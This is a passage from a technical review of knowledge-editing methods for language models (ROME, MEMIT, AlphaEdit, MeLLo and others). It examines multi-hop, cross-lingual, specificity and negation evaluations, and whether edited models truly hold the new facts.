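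That accuracy is close to what step-by-step recall would produce. In two-step chains, CODE's Llama model got 85.2% of the individual steps right. If success at each step were independent, it would get both right 73% of the time, and it did so 67.0% of the time. For three-step chains, the predicted figure is 63% and the observed figure is 59.0%. Methods that teach a model to reason in writing may therefore do well mostly because they help it reliably state each fact in free text and continue from there. This is useful to anyone who wants correct answers, but it doesn't show whether the new fact affects answers in which the model never states it.

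Self-refutation bears more directly on belief. A model that says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then corrects itself to Paris passes many recall tests, yet it hardly seems to believe the edit. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that self-refutation comes from overwriting isolated facts, because an unedited Qwen model made to begin its answer with the new fact retracted it 95.6% of the time. This is weak support, since an unedited model should correct a falsehood it was made to state. The drop to 6.6% when they added the story is more interesting. However, the story isn't always essential for multi-hop accuracy. Removing it cut CODE's two-step accuracy from 67.0% to 14.8% on Llama, but only from 75.3% to 62.0% on Qwen.

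### Looking the edit up

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and store edits in an external memory. Zhong and colleagues proposed one called MeLLo. The model splits off the first part of a question and answers it from its weights. A retrieval program then finds the stored edit most similar to that sub-question. The model checks whether the edit contradicts its answer, adopts the edit if so, and moves on to the next sub-question. For example, suppose the question asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen. The model first names Jared Kushner as the spouse, then the United States as his country. The memory contains an edit that makes Kushner a Canadian citizen, so the model switches to Canada and answers "Ottawa".

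When its memory held only one chain's edits, MeLLo correctly answered 38.9% of MQuAKE's counterfactual questions using GPT-J and 52.1% using GPT-3.5. When its memory held the edits for all 3,000 chains, accuracy with GPT-3.5 fell to 30.9%, largely because retrieval got harder. MeLLo found all the needed edits for 59.7% of chains, down from 88.1%.

Retrieval can also fail because the model divides a question differently from how the memory divides the facts. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this edit skipping. Suppose the memory holds a new fact about who is president of the United States, and a user asks where the First Lady was born. If the first sub-question is who the First Lady is, the model may answer from its old knowledge, because that sub-question doesn't match the stored fact about the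 president. The paper's method, IRAKE, searches the memory before dividing the question and uses the best match to guide the division, so the first sub-question becomes who the president is. It also uses solved examples of similar questions, and goes back to an unguided division if the guided one turns up no edits.

A correct final answer doesn't show that the system used the edit. Suppose an edit moves Lionel Messi to a different European club, and a question asks which continent his club is in. A model that still places him at a club he left years ago can also answer "Europe". *PokeMQA* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced hop-wise accuracy, a stricter score that counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer matches the expected chain. (Li, Zhang and colleagues use the same name for the share of individual steps that are correct, which is more lenient.) The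 table gives Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B on a filtered version of MQuAKE. In it, PokeMQA is also the name of Gu and colleagues' memory method, which uses a separately trained classifier to decide whether an edit applies.

| Method | Accuracy, one chain's edits | Hop-wise, one chain's edits | Accuracy, all edits | Hop-wise, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, chain-of-thought | 15.3 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
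| MEMIT, chain-of-thought | 18.0 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| MeLLo | 36.6 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 7.3 |
| PokeMQA | 48.2 | 33.6 | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| IRAKE | 65.3 | 46.3 | 55.2 | 44.8 |

More than two-thirds of MeLLo's correct answers in the first column did not follow the expected route. The gap between final-answer and hop-wise accuracy was widest in Gu and colleagues' test of real-world changes, where MeLLo with Llama 2 7B scored 97.7% on final answers and 0.21% hop-wise. They attribute this to shortcuts in its reasoning. Llama 2 may also have learned some of these changes in pre-training, a concern that led Zhong and colleagues to leave Vicuna out of the same test. Hop-wise accuracy, by contrast, is too strict, because it counts sound reasoning as wrong when it takes another path. For example, a model would fail if it correctly named the new First Lady without first naming the president.

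None of these scores shows that the model believes the edited fact. Its weights are unchanged, so without the edit memory it still gives Stanton as the creator of WALL-E. Sometimes the model doesn't even choose which fact to use. In *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Guo, Sun and colleagues use a separate small classifier to make that choice, because language models tend to favor what they learned in training over a retrieved edit. Their system answered 53.1% of questions correctly with Llama 3 8B and 60.8% with GPT-4o.

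One could instead attribute the belief to the whole system of model, memory and retrieval program, since its answers depend on the stored entry and would revert if someone deleted it. But edit skipping shows that this dependence can be narrow. As in a database where the query has to match the entry, the entry about the president affects questions that lead the system to look up who the president is, but may have no effect on a question about the First Lady.

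Memory methods are more useful here as a control for weight edits. With one chain's edits in memory, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the multi-hop questions, close to its 39.5% on the original facts with chain-of-thought prompting. The prompts differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the altered chains are no harder to follow than the originals when GPT-J can read the new facts. After ROME wrote the same facts into its weights, GPT-J answered 19.9%; after MEMIT did, it answered 11.8%.

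## Edits made in one language and tested in another

Translating a recall item keeps the fact but changes almost every token, so it is a stricter convergent test than rewording. In Chinese, even Danielle Darrieux's name and the word for English look nothing like their English forms. If the model's answers about her mother tongue all draw on one belief, an edit made in English should also change the answer in Chinese.

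Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, set out what an edited model should do in a second language. Their requirements lead to cross-lingual versions of two scores defined earlier. If $T$ translates from the language of the edit into the language of the test, then

$$\text{Cross-lingual generalization} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{q \in R_i}\mathbf{1}\big[f'(T(q)) = T(o_i^*)\big]$$

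$$\text{Cross-lingual specificity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{x \in O_i}\mathbf{1}\big[f'(T(x)) = f(T(x))\big]$$

The first score requires one particular translated answer, so a model can fail by spelling a foreign name in an unexpected way.

### English edits and Chinese questions

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 translate 1,037 test items from zsRE into Chinese, and three translators corrected about 6% of them. They then edited four models with 7 billion parameters, two LLaMA models adapted to Chinese and two from the bilingual Baichuan family. Baichuan2 was the strongest of the four in both languages. These are its exact-match percentages on reworded questions:

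| Method | English edit, English question | English edit, Chinese question | Chinese edit, Chinese question | Chinese edit, English question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 59.9 | 7.5 | 83.7 | 1.1 |
| MEMIT | 73.2 | 11.1 | 88.5 | 1.4 |
| IKE (in-context) | 70.3 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 69.7 |

ROME edits written in Chinese reached 83.7% on the same Chinese questions where edits written in English reached 7.5%, so weak Chinese can't explain the low score. For IKE, the language of the edit made almost no difference. Baichuan2 can evidently read a new fact in English and give the matching answer in Chinese, but ROME and MEMIT don't store the fact in a form that lets the model do this.

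Wang and colleagues also conclude that most methods edit less reliably in Chinese, and suggest that the cause is the models' weaker Chinese. Their figures make this doubtful. After ROME edits in Chinese, Baichuan2 scored 35.6 for word overlap (F1) on the recall item but 90.4 on Chinese rewordings of it. The model should not do so much better on rewordings than on the prompt that ROME optimized. The most likely explanation is that the recall item was asked in English.

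An edit made in one language can damage unrelated answers in another, even when the model doesn't learn the new fact in that second language. One of the LLaMA models, fine-tuned on English edits, answered 0.1% of the Chinese rewordings correctly, yet only 32.1% of its answers to unrelated Chinese questions stayed the same, compared with 55.1% in English. IKE left 4.6% of the unrelated Chinese answers unchanged in the same model, although many of the changes may have been small, since the word-overlap score was 41.6. ROME and MEMIT left 85.0% and 93.5% unchanged, but their edits had little effect of any kind in Chinese, so these high specificity scores are weak evidence that the edits were precise.

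### Multi-hop questions and edits supplied as text

In *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* (2024), Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues translated one edit from each MQuAKE chain into German, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili. Averaged over these languages and English, Llama 2 7B answered 1.9% of the multi-hop questions correctly after ROME edits and 0.4% after MEMIT edits. Weight edits also do badly on multi-hop questions in English, so these averages are weak evidence about transfer between languages.

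Memory methods gave more informative results. With a multilingual retriever, MeLLo reached about 20% accuracy for edits in languages written in the Latin alphabet and about 11% for the others. Edits in Swahili, which has less training text, did better than those in Chinese, Russian or Hindi. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute this to script, because models tend to split non-Latin text into more tokens and represent it less well. But the failures often came from the retriever. In a sample of 30 cases with Hindi edits, 60% failed after the retriever found the wrong edit, compared with 3.6% for English edits. Another system retrieved the right English edit when asked where Bob Dylan was born, but with German edits it retrieved one about the language he speaks.

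Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, achieved much more transfer by training the model in advance to use edits across languages. Each cross-lingual training example pairs an edit in one language with a question and answer in another, and the edit should not affect some of these questions. A second stage of training teaches the model to prefer answers in the proper form for the target language. After training, the user supplies each new fact as text, as with other in-context edits.

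After English edits to Llama 2 7B, the new method scored 94.8 for word overlap on Chinese recall items, compared with 67.8 for IKE and 49.9 for ROME. Even ROME's score overstates its success, because fine-tuning a single layer scored 51.8 in Chinese although many of its edits had failed in English. On Chinese portability questions, the new method scored 77.4 and ROME scored 51.8. Across eleven languages other than English, the new method's recall scores ranged from 85.7 to 93.1, while ROME's ranged from 35.4 to 60.8.

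When Wu and colleagues removed the cross-lingual examples from the training data, the Chinese recall score fell to 76.9. Much of the gain therefore comes from the model learning to answer in one language from a statement in another. This skill is useful in a product, but the method never stores individual facts in the weights, so the result doesn't show that a fact stored there would transfer between languages.

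### Two causes of failed transfer

In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined why weight edits transfer so poorly between languages. They edited Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, using English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese versions of zsRE and CounterFact.

ROME's key depends on the language of the edit. In another language the same subject produces a different key, $k_2$, and the edited matrix returns

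$$\hat{W}k_2 = Wk_2 + \alpha r_1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\langle k_1, k_2\rangle}{\langle k_1, k_1\rangle}$$

Here $\langle a, b\rangle$ is short for $a^{\top}C^{-1}b$, with the same $C$ as in ROME's update. The vector $r_1$ is the change that the English edit makes to the layer's output for the English key $k_1$, and $\alpha$ is the share of that change that reaches the other language. An edit made directly in the second language would instead add some vector $r_2$. Part of $r_2$ points along $r_1$, and the rest, $r_2^{\perp}$, is at right angles to it, so that $r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^{\perp}$. The squared difference between what the English edit delivers and what a native edit would deliver, relative to the size of $r_1$, is then

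$$\frac{\lVert r_2 - \alpha r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}$$

The first term is large when too little of the change reaches the test language. The second is large when the change points in a different direction from a native edit, and making the change stronger cannot correct that. For Hindi at layer 20 of Llama, $\alpha$ averaged 0.025 and $\gamma$ averaged 0.231, so the first term is about 0.04. The perpendicular part had a relative length of 0.901, so the second term is about 0.81. The difference in direction therefore accounts for about 95% of the error.

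Verma and colleagues checked whether they had edited the wrong layer. They chose the best of seven layers separately for each of 82 facts, using knowledge of the target-language edit, but the orthogonal component was still between 0.77 and 0.80. It also did not shrink for longer answers, which ranged from 1 to 16 tokens. Three kinds of statistical model that tried to predict the target-language change from the English one explained less than 4% of its variance at layer 20.

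They then trained the models to give a subject's name and its translations similar internal representations. The table shows the effect on English ROME edits to Llama. Efficacy is the percentage score on CounterFact's comparison test.

| Test language | Share reaching it ($\alpha$), before → after | Right-angled part, before → after | Efficacy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.913 → 0.861 | 72.6 → 61.2 |
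| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.901 → 0.952 | 49.6 → 50.2 |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.882 → 0.941 | 46.7 → 59.2 |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.966 → 0.960 | 33.6 → 39.5 |

After alignment, far more of the edit reached the other languages, but its direction was no better and its success improved in only some of them. Even the gain in Urdu may not reflect better transfer, because efficacy in English rose by a similar amount, from 50.8% to 63.6%. On Gemma, alignment lowered ROME's efficacy in 14 of 15 combinations of language and layer. It also lowered Llama's score on a multilingual inference test by 4 to 8 percentage points.

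ROME's English efficacy was only 50.8%, so about half of its edits failed even in English. AlphaEdit provides a better test. Its English edits to Llama passed on 97.0% of CounterFact items in English and 89.6% in German, but on only 54 to 59% in the other three languages. On average, they multiplied the odds of the new answer over the old one by about 2,600 in English, 100 in German and 1.3 in Hindi. But even edits written in Hindi multiplied the Hindi odds by only about 2.3, so much of the gap between English and Hindi comes from how weakly AlphaEdit edits Hindi.

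AlphaEdit on Gemma is an exception to the general pattern. Its English edits to CounterFact facts shifted the odds in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese more than edits made in those languages did. Without specificity scores for these edits, we can't tell whether the fact transferred or the edit pushed many answers towards the target.

### From failed transfer to "no shared belief"

Verma and colleagues reject the inference that the model has a separate belief in each language. They note that their results don't rule out shared representations, and that the layer an editor changes need not be the one where the model retrieves the fact.

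For 21 facts, they also calculated the change that ROME would make for an English paraphrase of the edited prompt. Its right-angled part was 0.718, compared with 0.826 for German, 0.941 for Hindi and 1.031 for Chinese, yet ROME edits usually pass paraphrase tests. Evidently, many different changes to a layer's output can produce the same answer, and ROME's optimization finds one of them. A large right-angled part therefore doesn't show that the English change would fail in Hindi if it arrived at full strength. The size of the overall error also only weakly predicted how much worse English edits did than native ones, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.22.

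The direction probably matters more across languages than within one. ROME's optimization makes a particular English word likely, and a Hindi answer needs a different word. If the edit acts late in the model, near the output, it may promote the word "English" without changing anything the model would translate into Hindi. That would be a fault in where and how ROME edits the model, and the model could still have a belief shared across languages that the edit didn't change.

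Other evidence about sharing is mixed. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, found that English and Chinese factual sentences often activate the same neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. They pooled about 100,000 sentences per language, however, so the shared neurons could respond to factual sentences in general rather than to one fact. *CLM-Bench* (2026) reports that Chinese and English edits are nearly at right angles and simply add together, which suggests separate storage. But this evidence also comes from the changes that editors make. (Comparing the gradients that one fact produces in two languages would depend less on an editor's choices.)

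### Facts the model learned in training

As with multi-hop questions, it is fairer to compare edited facts with ordinary facts than to expect perfect transfer, because unedited models are also inconsistent across languages. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark in 31 languages, found that even for the best models it tested, fewer than half of the questions answered correctly overlapped between languages.

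A model can give the same answer in two languages without sharing the fact between them, because its training text may have contained the fact in both. *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) suggests that this duplication explains much of the agreement between distant languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this by removing particular facts from the Persian text used to continue a model's training, so that the model had to rely on what it had learned in English. Once the researchers had also removed cues that made the answers easy to guess, only a small fraction of the English knowledge transferred. Facts about subjects that were rare in English text transferred at close to chance level.

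This is the closest counterpart to an English edit, because the model learns the fact in one language and answers in another. If we accept that the model believed those facts in English, then an edit that fails to reach Persian or Chinese may still have produced a belief. The failure shows only that the state behind the English answer doesn't control the answers in the other language. Specific training can change this. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) found in *PolyFact* that rewarding consistent answers improved a multilingual model's free-form recall, including in languages absent from that training.

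### Script, names and weak languages

In unedited models, a shared script is a good predictor of transfer between languages. In *ECLeKTic* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred knowledge easily among languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the others. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) found that edits also transfer mostly between languages that share a script. Shared tokens could explain this, but the languages may also differ in how much training text they have and how often that text repeats the same facts.

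Hindi and Urdu have much the same grammar and everyday vocabulary but different scripts. In Verma and colleagues' results for Llama on CounterFact, a ROME edit made in Hindi raised the log odds of the new answer by 0.73 in Hindi but only 0.07 in Urdu. This counts against their suggestion that word order and grammar explain the poor transfer. With AlphaEdit, however, the increases were 0.82 in Hindi and 0.71 in Urdu, so a change of script doesn't always prevent an edit from transferring.

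Weak ability in the target language is the easiest rival explanation to control for. Wang and colleagues and Verma and colleagues both controlled for it by making the same edits directly in the target language. In-context edits are another control, because the model must understand the question and produce the answer in that language. *ECLeKTic* reports that transfer averaged 78.6 from Hindi but 59.6 into Hindi. Difficulty in retrieving or expressing facts in Hindi could explain that asymmetry, while a simple lack of shared storage would not.

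The spelling of names is harder to rule out. Exact-match scoring penalizes an unexpected spelling of the answer, and Verma and colleagues' comparison of two fixed answers avoids only part of this problem. The spelling of the subject's name also matters, because ROME computes its key from that name. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that unedited models rarely recall a fact consistently across languages if they fail to match the names of its entities, and that prompts that help them do so improve consistency. To test an edit in a similar way, a researcher could edit the fact in English and then ask the Chinese question with Darrieux's name in both scripts. If the answer changed only when the English spelling was present, the edit would have failed to connect two names for one person, as can also happen with an alias in English.

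## Specificity: neighbouring facts, edited contexts and negation

ROME stores an edit under the subject's name, so a question that uses another name for the subject may not retrieve it. For the same reason, the name can trigger the new answer even in sentences unrelated to the edited fact. The usual specificity tests would mostly miss this because their questions leave out the subject's name.

### Neighbours without the subject's name

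For the Darrieux edit, Meng and colleagues wrote the neighbourhood prompts by putting the names of other French speakers into randomly chosen wordings, as in "The native language of Montesquieu is". ROME should do well on these prompts. As with translated names, the share of an edit that reaches another name depends on how similar the two keys are, so it is close to zero unless Montesquieu's key resembles Darrieux's. A high neighbourhood score after a ROME edit therefore mostly confirms that the two names have different keys. It is weak evidence of what the model does once Darrieux's name has appeared and triggered the edited value.

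### The edit in front of the question

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, tested prompts that do mention the edited subject. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely. They call such edits "loud facts".

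The CounterFact+ benchmark puts the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model assigned a higher probability to the true object than to the edit target.

| Model | Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Fall |
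|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 78 | 52 | 26 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 33 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 | 62 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 45 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 25 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 |

The unedited models also do worse, probably because the added sentence contains "English" and models tend to repeat recent words. (*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) describes a similar effect in GPT-Neo, which completed negated statements wrongly much more often when the prompt began with the positive form of the statement.) After subtracting the unedited model's drop, GPT-J loses a further 26 points with ROME, 22 with MEMIT and only 5 with constrained fine-tuning. On GPT-2 XL, adding the sentence moves ROME from nearly the best specificity score to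 the worst.

A comparison of "French" with "English" can't detect a rise in "Vatican", so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the edit:

$$\sum_{w} P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}$$

On GPT-J, adding the edited statement multiplied this divergence by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. Only these ratios are usable, because the values themselves, around 0.00001, are too small to be mathematically consistent with the changes in probability that the same study reports. The code may have averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing.

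### Too much attention to the edited name

CounterFact+ prompts contain both the subject's name and the target word, so either could cause a wrong answer. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, also tested prompts with the name alone. For example, after editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, they asked what colour the tower is. The table gives their results for GPT-J on 1,683 facts, again as the percentage of prompts on which the true answer beat the edit target. PMET is a later editing method related to MEMIT.

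| Method | Other subjects | Other subjects, after the edited statement | Other facts about the edited subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| ROME | 79.5 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| MEMIT | 82.5 | 30.6 | 17.4 |
| PMET | 81.5 | 39.8 | 27.7 |

On the questions in the last column, the ROME-edited model gave the edit target an average probability of 48.4% and the correct answer 3.3%. No belief about the tower's location could justify answering "New York" to a question about its colour. Relation specificity in RippleEdits tests the same thing, and scores were also low for popular subjects. Yao and colleagues found much less damage with their own questions, so the amount of damage found depends on the questions used.

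Wang and colleagues traced these errors to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw information from earlier words in the prompt. At the end of the prompt, some attention heads in the edited model put too much weight on the last token of the edited subject. The overall change in attention correlated with the target's probability at 0.49 for neighbours and 0.62 for the subject's other attributes. To test whether attention caused the errors, they recorded the unedited model's attention weights on the same prompts and inserted them into ten consecutive layers of the edited model. The target's probability fell by 54.0% on one task and 89.6% on the other, with the edit still in place.

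In the same study, adding a penalty for this shift in attention to the editing process improved the two specificity scores by up to 130.9% and 295.8% in relative terms, while edit success fell by only 0.19%. Two edits can therefore score almost the same on the recall item even when one affects other answers much more than the other.

The keys explain why an edit so easily disturbs other facts about the same subject. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, used MEMIT to edit two facts about one subject in GPT-J, such as a basketball player's team and his citizenship. The two keys were almost identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1, and the second edit often undid the first. ROME and PMET had the same problem. Fine-tuning, MEND and Knowledge Neurons showed little of it, though they were generally less effective at editing. At the point where MEMIT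 makes its change, the key identifies the subject but barely reflects which fact the editor means to change.

### A link between a name and a word

These findings suggest an alternative to belief. The edit may create a link from "Darrieux" to "English", so that the name makes the word likely whatever the sentence says about her. The two hypotheses predict the following answers:

| Prompt after the edit | If the model believes the new fact | If the name only evokes the word |
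|---|---|---|
| Darrieux's mother tongue is | English | English |
| Montesquieu's native language is | French | French |
| The same, after a sentence about Darrieux | French | English |
| Darrieux's profession is | actress | English |
| Darrieux's mother tongue is not | some other language | English |
| True or false: her mother tongue is English | true | no change from before |

Recall items and ordinary neighbourhood prompts can't distinguish the two hypotheses, since both predict the same answers. But a bare link can't explain all the results. After ROME edits, GPT-J correctly answered about half of Yao and colleagues' one-step inference questions, whose answers are usually different words from the edit target. Some of those successes might occur because an edit can also promote related words, as the "Vatican" example shows.

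### Negated edits and negated questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, compare editing to an adversarial attack, such as a tiny change to a photograph of a panda that makes a classifier label it a gibbon. An editing method also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and nothing in the procedure requires the change to work through the meaning of the sentence. They tested nine methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made 2,000 edits for each of four datasets, in batches of 100.

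Every edit had a positive version ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English") and a negated one ("is not English"), and so did every query. The researchers counted how often the model produced the target in each of the four pairings of edit and query. When only one of the two is negated, the target is the wrong answer. The table gives exact-match percentages for MEMIT. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which the model judged whether the new fact was true.

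| Model and dataset | Positive edit, positive query | Positive edit, negated query | Negated edit, negated query | Negated edit, positive query | Judged true after positive edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama, zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama, MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama, Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
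| Qwen, multi-CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 84.9 | 74.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen, zsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 14.9 |
| Qwen, Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 43.6 | 39.4 | 13.6 |

On multi-CounterFact, Llama also produced the target after "not" for about 70% of the MEMIT edits it recalled, as would be expected if the edits had linked the subject's name to the target word. Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods "collapse entirely" under negation on all four datasets.

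Their figures for Wiki-Counterfact contradict this. Across the nine methods, Llama produced the target in only 4.2 to 8.2% of negated queries on that dataset. For MEMIT, that is at most 8% of the edits that Llama recalled. Liu and colleagues write that these error rates are usually higher on Wiki-Counterfact than on the other datasets, but their table shows the reverse. The edits are weaker on Wiki-Counterfact, which may make them easier for "not" to override, but this can't fully explain the low rates, because Qwen recalled only 69.9% of its MQuAKE edits and still produced the target in 45.6% of negated queries.

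The looser comparison test gives a different result on the same Wiki-Counterfact queries. After "not", the new object was still more probable than the old one in 76 to 81% of cases. Llama usually answered with neither object, but if an edit had changed "French" to "English", it would typically still rate "English" as more probable than "French". A model that believed the edit should favour "French", since "not French" would now be true.

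The methods look even worse on negated edits. After an edit to "is not English", Llama completed the positive sentence with "English" 81.5% of the time. This is probably because these models read from left to right, so their internal state at Darrieux's name can't depend on a "not" that comes later. The editor makes "English" likely by changing the value stored under the name, and the model retrieves that value in positive sentences too. This is good evidence that the editor ignores the meaning of the sentence it receives. It isn't evidence that the edit failed to produce a belief, because the editor could have used a sentence denying that Darrieux's mother tongue is English to plant the belief that it is.

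### How unedited models handle "not"

A positive edit followed by a negated query is the pairing that bears on belief. Interpreting the result requires knowing how often the unedited model completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", which Liu and colleagues don't report. The small model in Hase and colleagues' synthetic world couldn't handle negation even before editing, and larger models may have the same trouble.

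Language models often give the same answer when a question is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models questions in positive and negated form. Depending on the model, 37 to 71% of the correct answers stayed the same under negation, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" Some of the prompts are sentence completions built from RippleEdits facts, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", and closely resemble Liu and colleagues' queries. On these, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer only 13.5% of the time, and even Claude Sonnet 5 did so only 51.0% of the time.

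Unedited Llama repeated 86.5% of its correct answers after "not", compared with about 70% for MEMIT's successful edits on multi-CounterFact. The comparison is rough, because the Llama versions, facts and scoring methods differ, but the negation failures on multi-CounterFact are no worse than one would expect for facts that Llama learned in pre-training. If these failures show that the model doesn't believe the edit, they also show that it doesn't believe most of what it learned in pre-training.

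A model can also respond to "not" in the right way and still give the wrong completion. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each with one right and one wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the right answer on 95.2% of positive prompts and 50.5% of negated ones. Yet in 97.4% of pairs, adding "not" moved its preference in the right direction. Attention in the later layers was raising the odds of the associated answer again, and disabling it increased accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8%. A better test of an edit would therefore measure how far "not" lowers the odds of "English" relative to "French", and compare that with the shift for a fact the model already knew.

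Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer under negation more often when they were initially more confident in it. Edits make models very confident. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-J gave the target of a MEMIT edit an average probability of 96.8% on the recall item. A model could therefore repeat an edited answer under negation simply because the editor raised its probability too much. A fair comparison would match edited and ordinary facts for confidence.

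Some of the apparent errors may predate the edit. Before the edit, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English" was true, and Yoon and colleagues found that models favour particular answers after "not". If the model already often completed the sentence with "English", the same completion after the edit doesn't show that the edit caused it.

Training models to handle negation better could make the test more informative. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to move further from its confident answers when a prompt negated them. On one set of factual questions, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6%, with little loss of general ability. If researchers edited a model trained this way and it still wrote "not English", a general weakness with negation would no longer be a good explanation.

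### The same fact as true or false

Liu and colleagues' other test keeps the fact and changes the form of the answer. The model reads "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" and must reply "True" or "False". This tests convergent validity by measuring the same belief with a second method, which is unusually different from the first because the correct reply doesn't contain the word that the editor made likely. On Qwen, MEMIT had 93.4% efficacy but only 37.3% accuracy on this test. The gap was smaller on Llama, at 98.2% and 64.6%, where AlphaEdit reached 76.5% accuracy on the True/False test.

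The scoring makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Liu and colleagues leave out statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, but they apparently keep those that went from true to false and count them as failures. Suppose a model judged 20 of 100 new facts true before editing, and afterwards accepts 15 of those 20 and 32 of the other 80. It now accepts 47 of the 100, but because the 15 are left out, its reported accuracy would be 32 out of 85, or 38%.

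The correct reply on the true-or-false check is always "True", so the check can't distinguish a changed belief from a general change in willingness to agree. The EMMET method recalled only 38.2% of Qwen's MQuAKE edits but scored 74.1% on this check, which looks more like a tendency to agree than a belief. The instructions also tell the model to be a strict fact-checker, which could make it less willing to agree. A better version would include the old fact, which the model should call false after the edit, and the claim that Montesquieu's native language was English, which it should call false both before and after.

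Unedited models are inconsistent across formats too. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B, using six formats that included sentence completion, multiple choice and true-or-false judgements. In 47.9% of cases where the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and was competent in another, the fact didn't appear in the second format when it should have. In related models, they found small groups of components necessary for retrieving a single fact in a single format. Removing such a group from OLMo 2 7B cut accuracy on a fact about a country's official language by 29 to 89% in that format, but by at most 8% in the others.

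This weakens any argument that a belief must show up in every format. But ordinary facts carry over best to true-or-false judgement. In Elhelo and colleagues' data, 76 to 94% of the facts that the model had learned to produce in its own words also passed the true-or-false test on schedule. By that standard, Qwen's 37.3% is low, even allowing for Liu and colleagues' scoring, while AlphaEdit's 76.5% on Llama is close to normal. This baseline is also approximate, because the two studies used different models and facts. For Qwen at least, the true-or-false result is better evidence that edited facts differ from ordinary ones than the negation result is.

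### Methods that don't target the name

All nine methods that Liu and colleagues tested locate a subject token and change what the model retrieves there. The study left out external memories and methods like MEND that train a separate network, so its negation results don't extend to those. The evidence on leakage is broader. Wang and colleagues found severe specificity failures in all three families they tested: locate-then-edit methods, methods that preserve the original weights, and methods that learn how to edit. In CounterFact+, however, constrained fine-tuning did only slightly worse than no edit after accounting for the effect of the added sentence itself.

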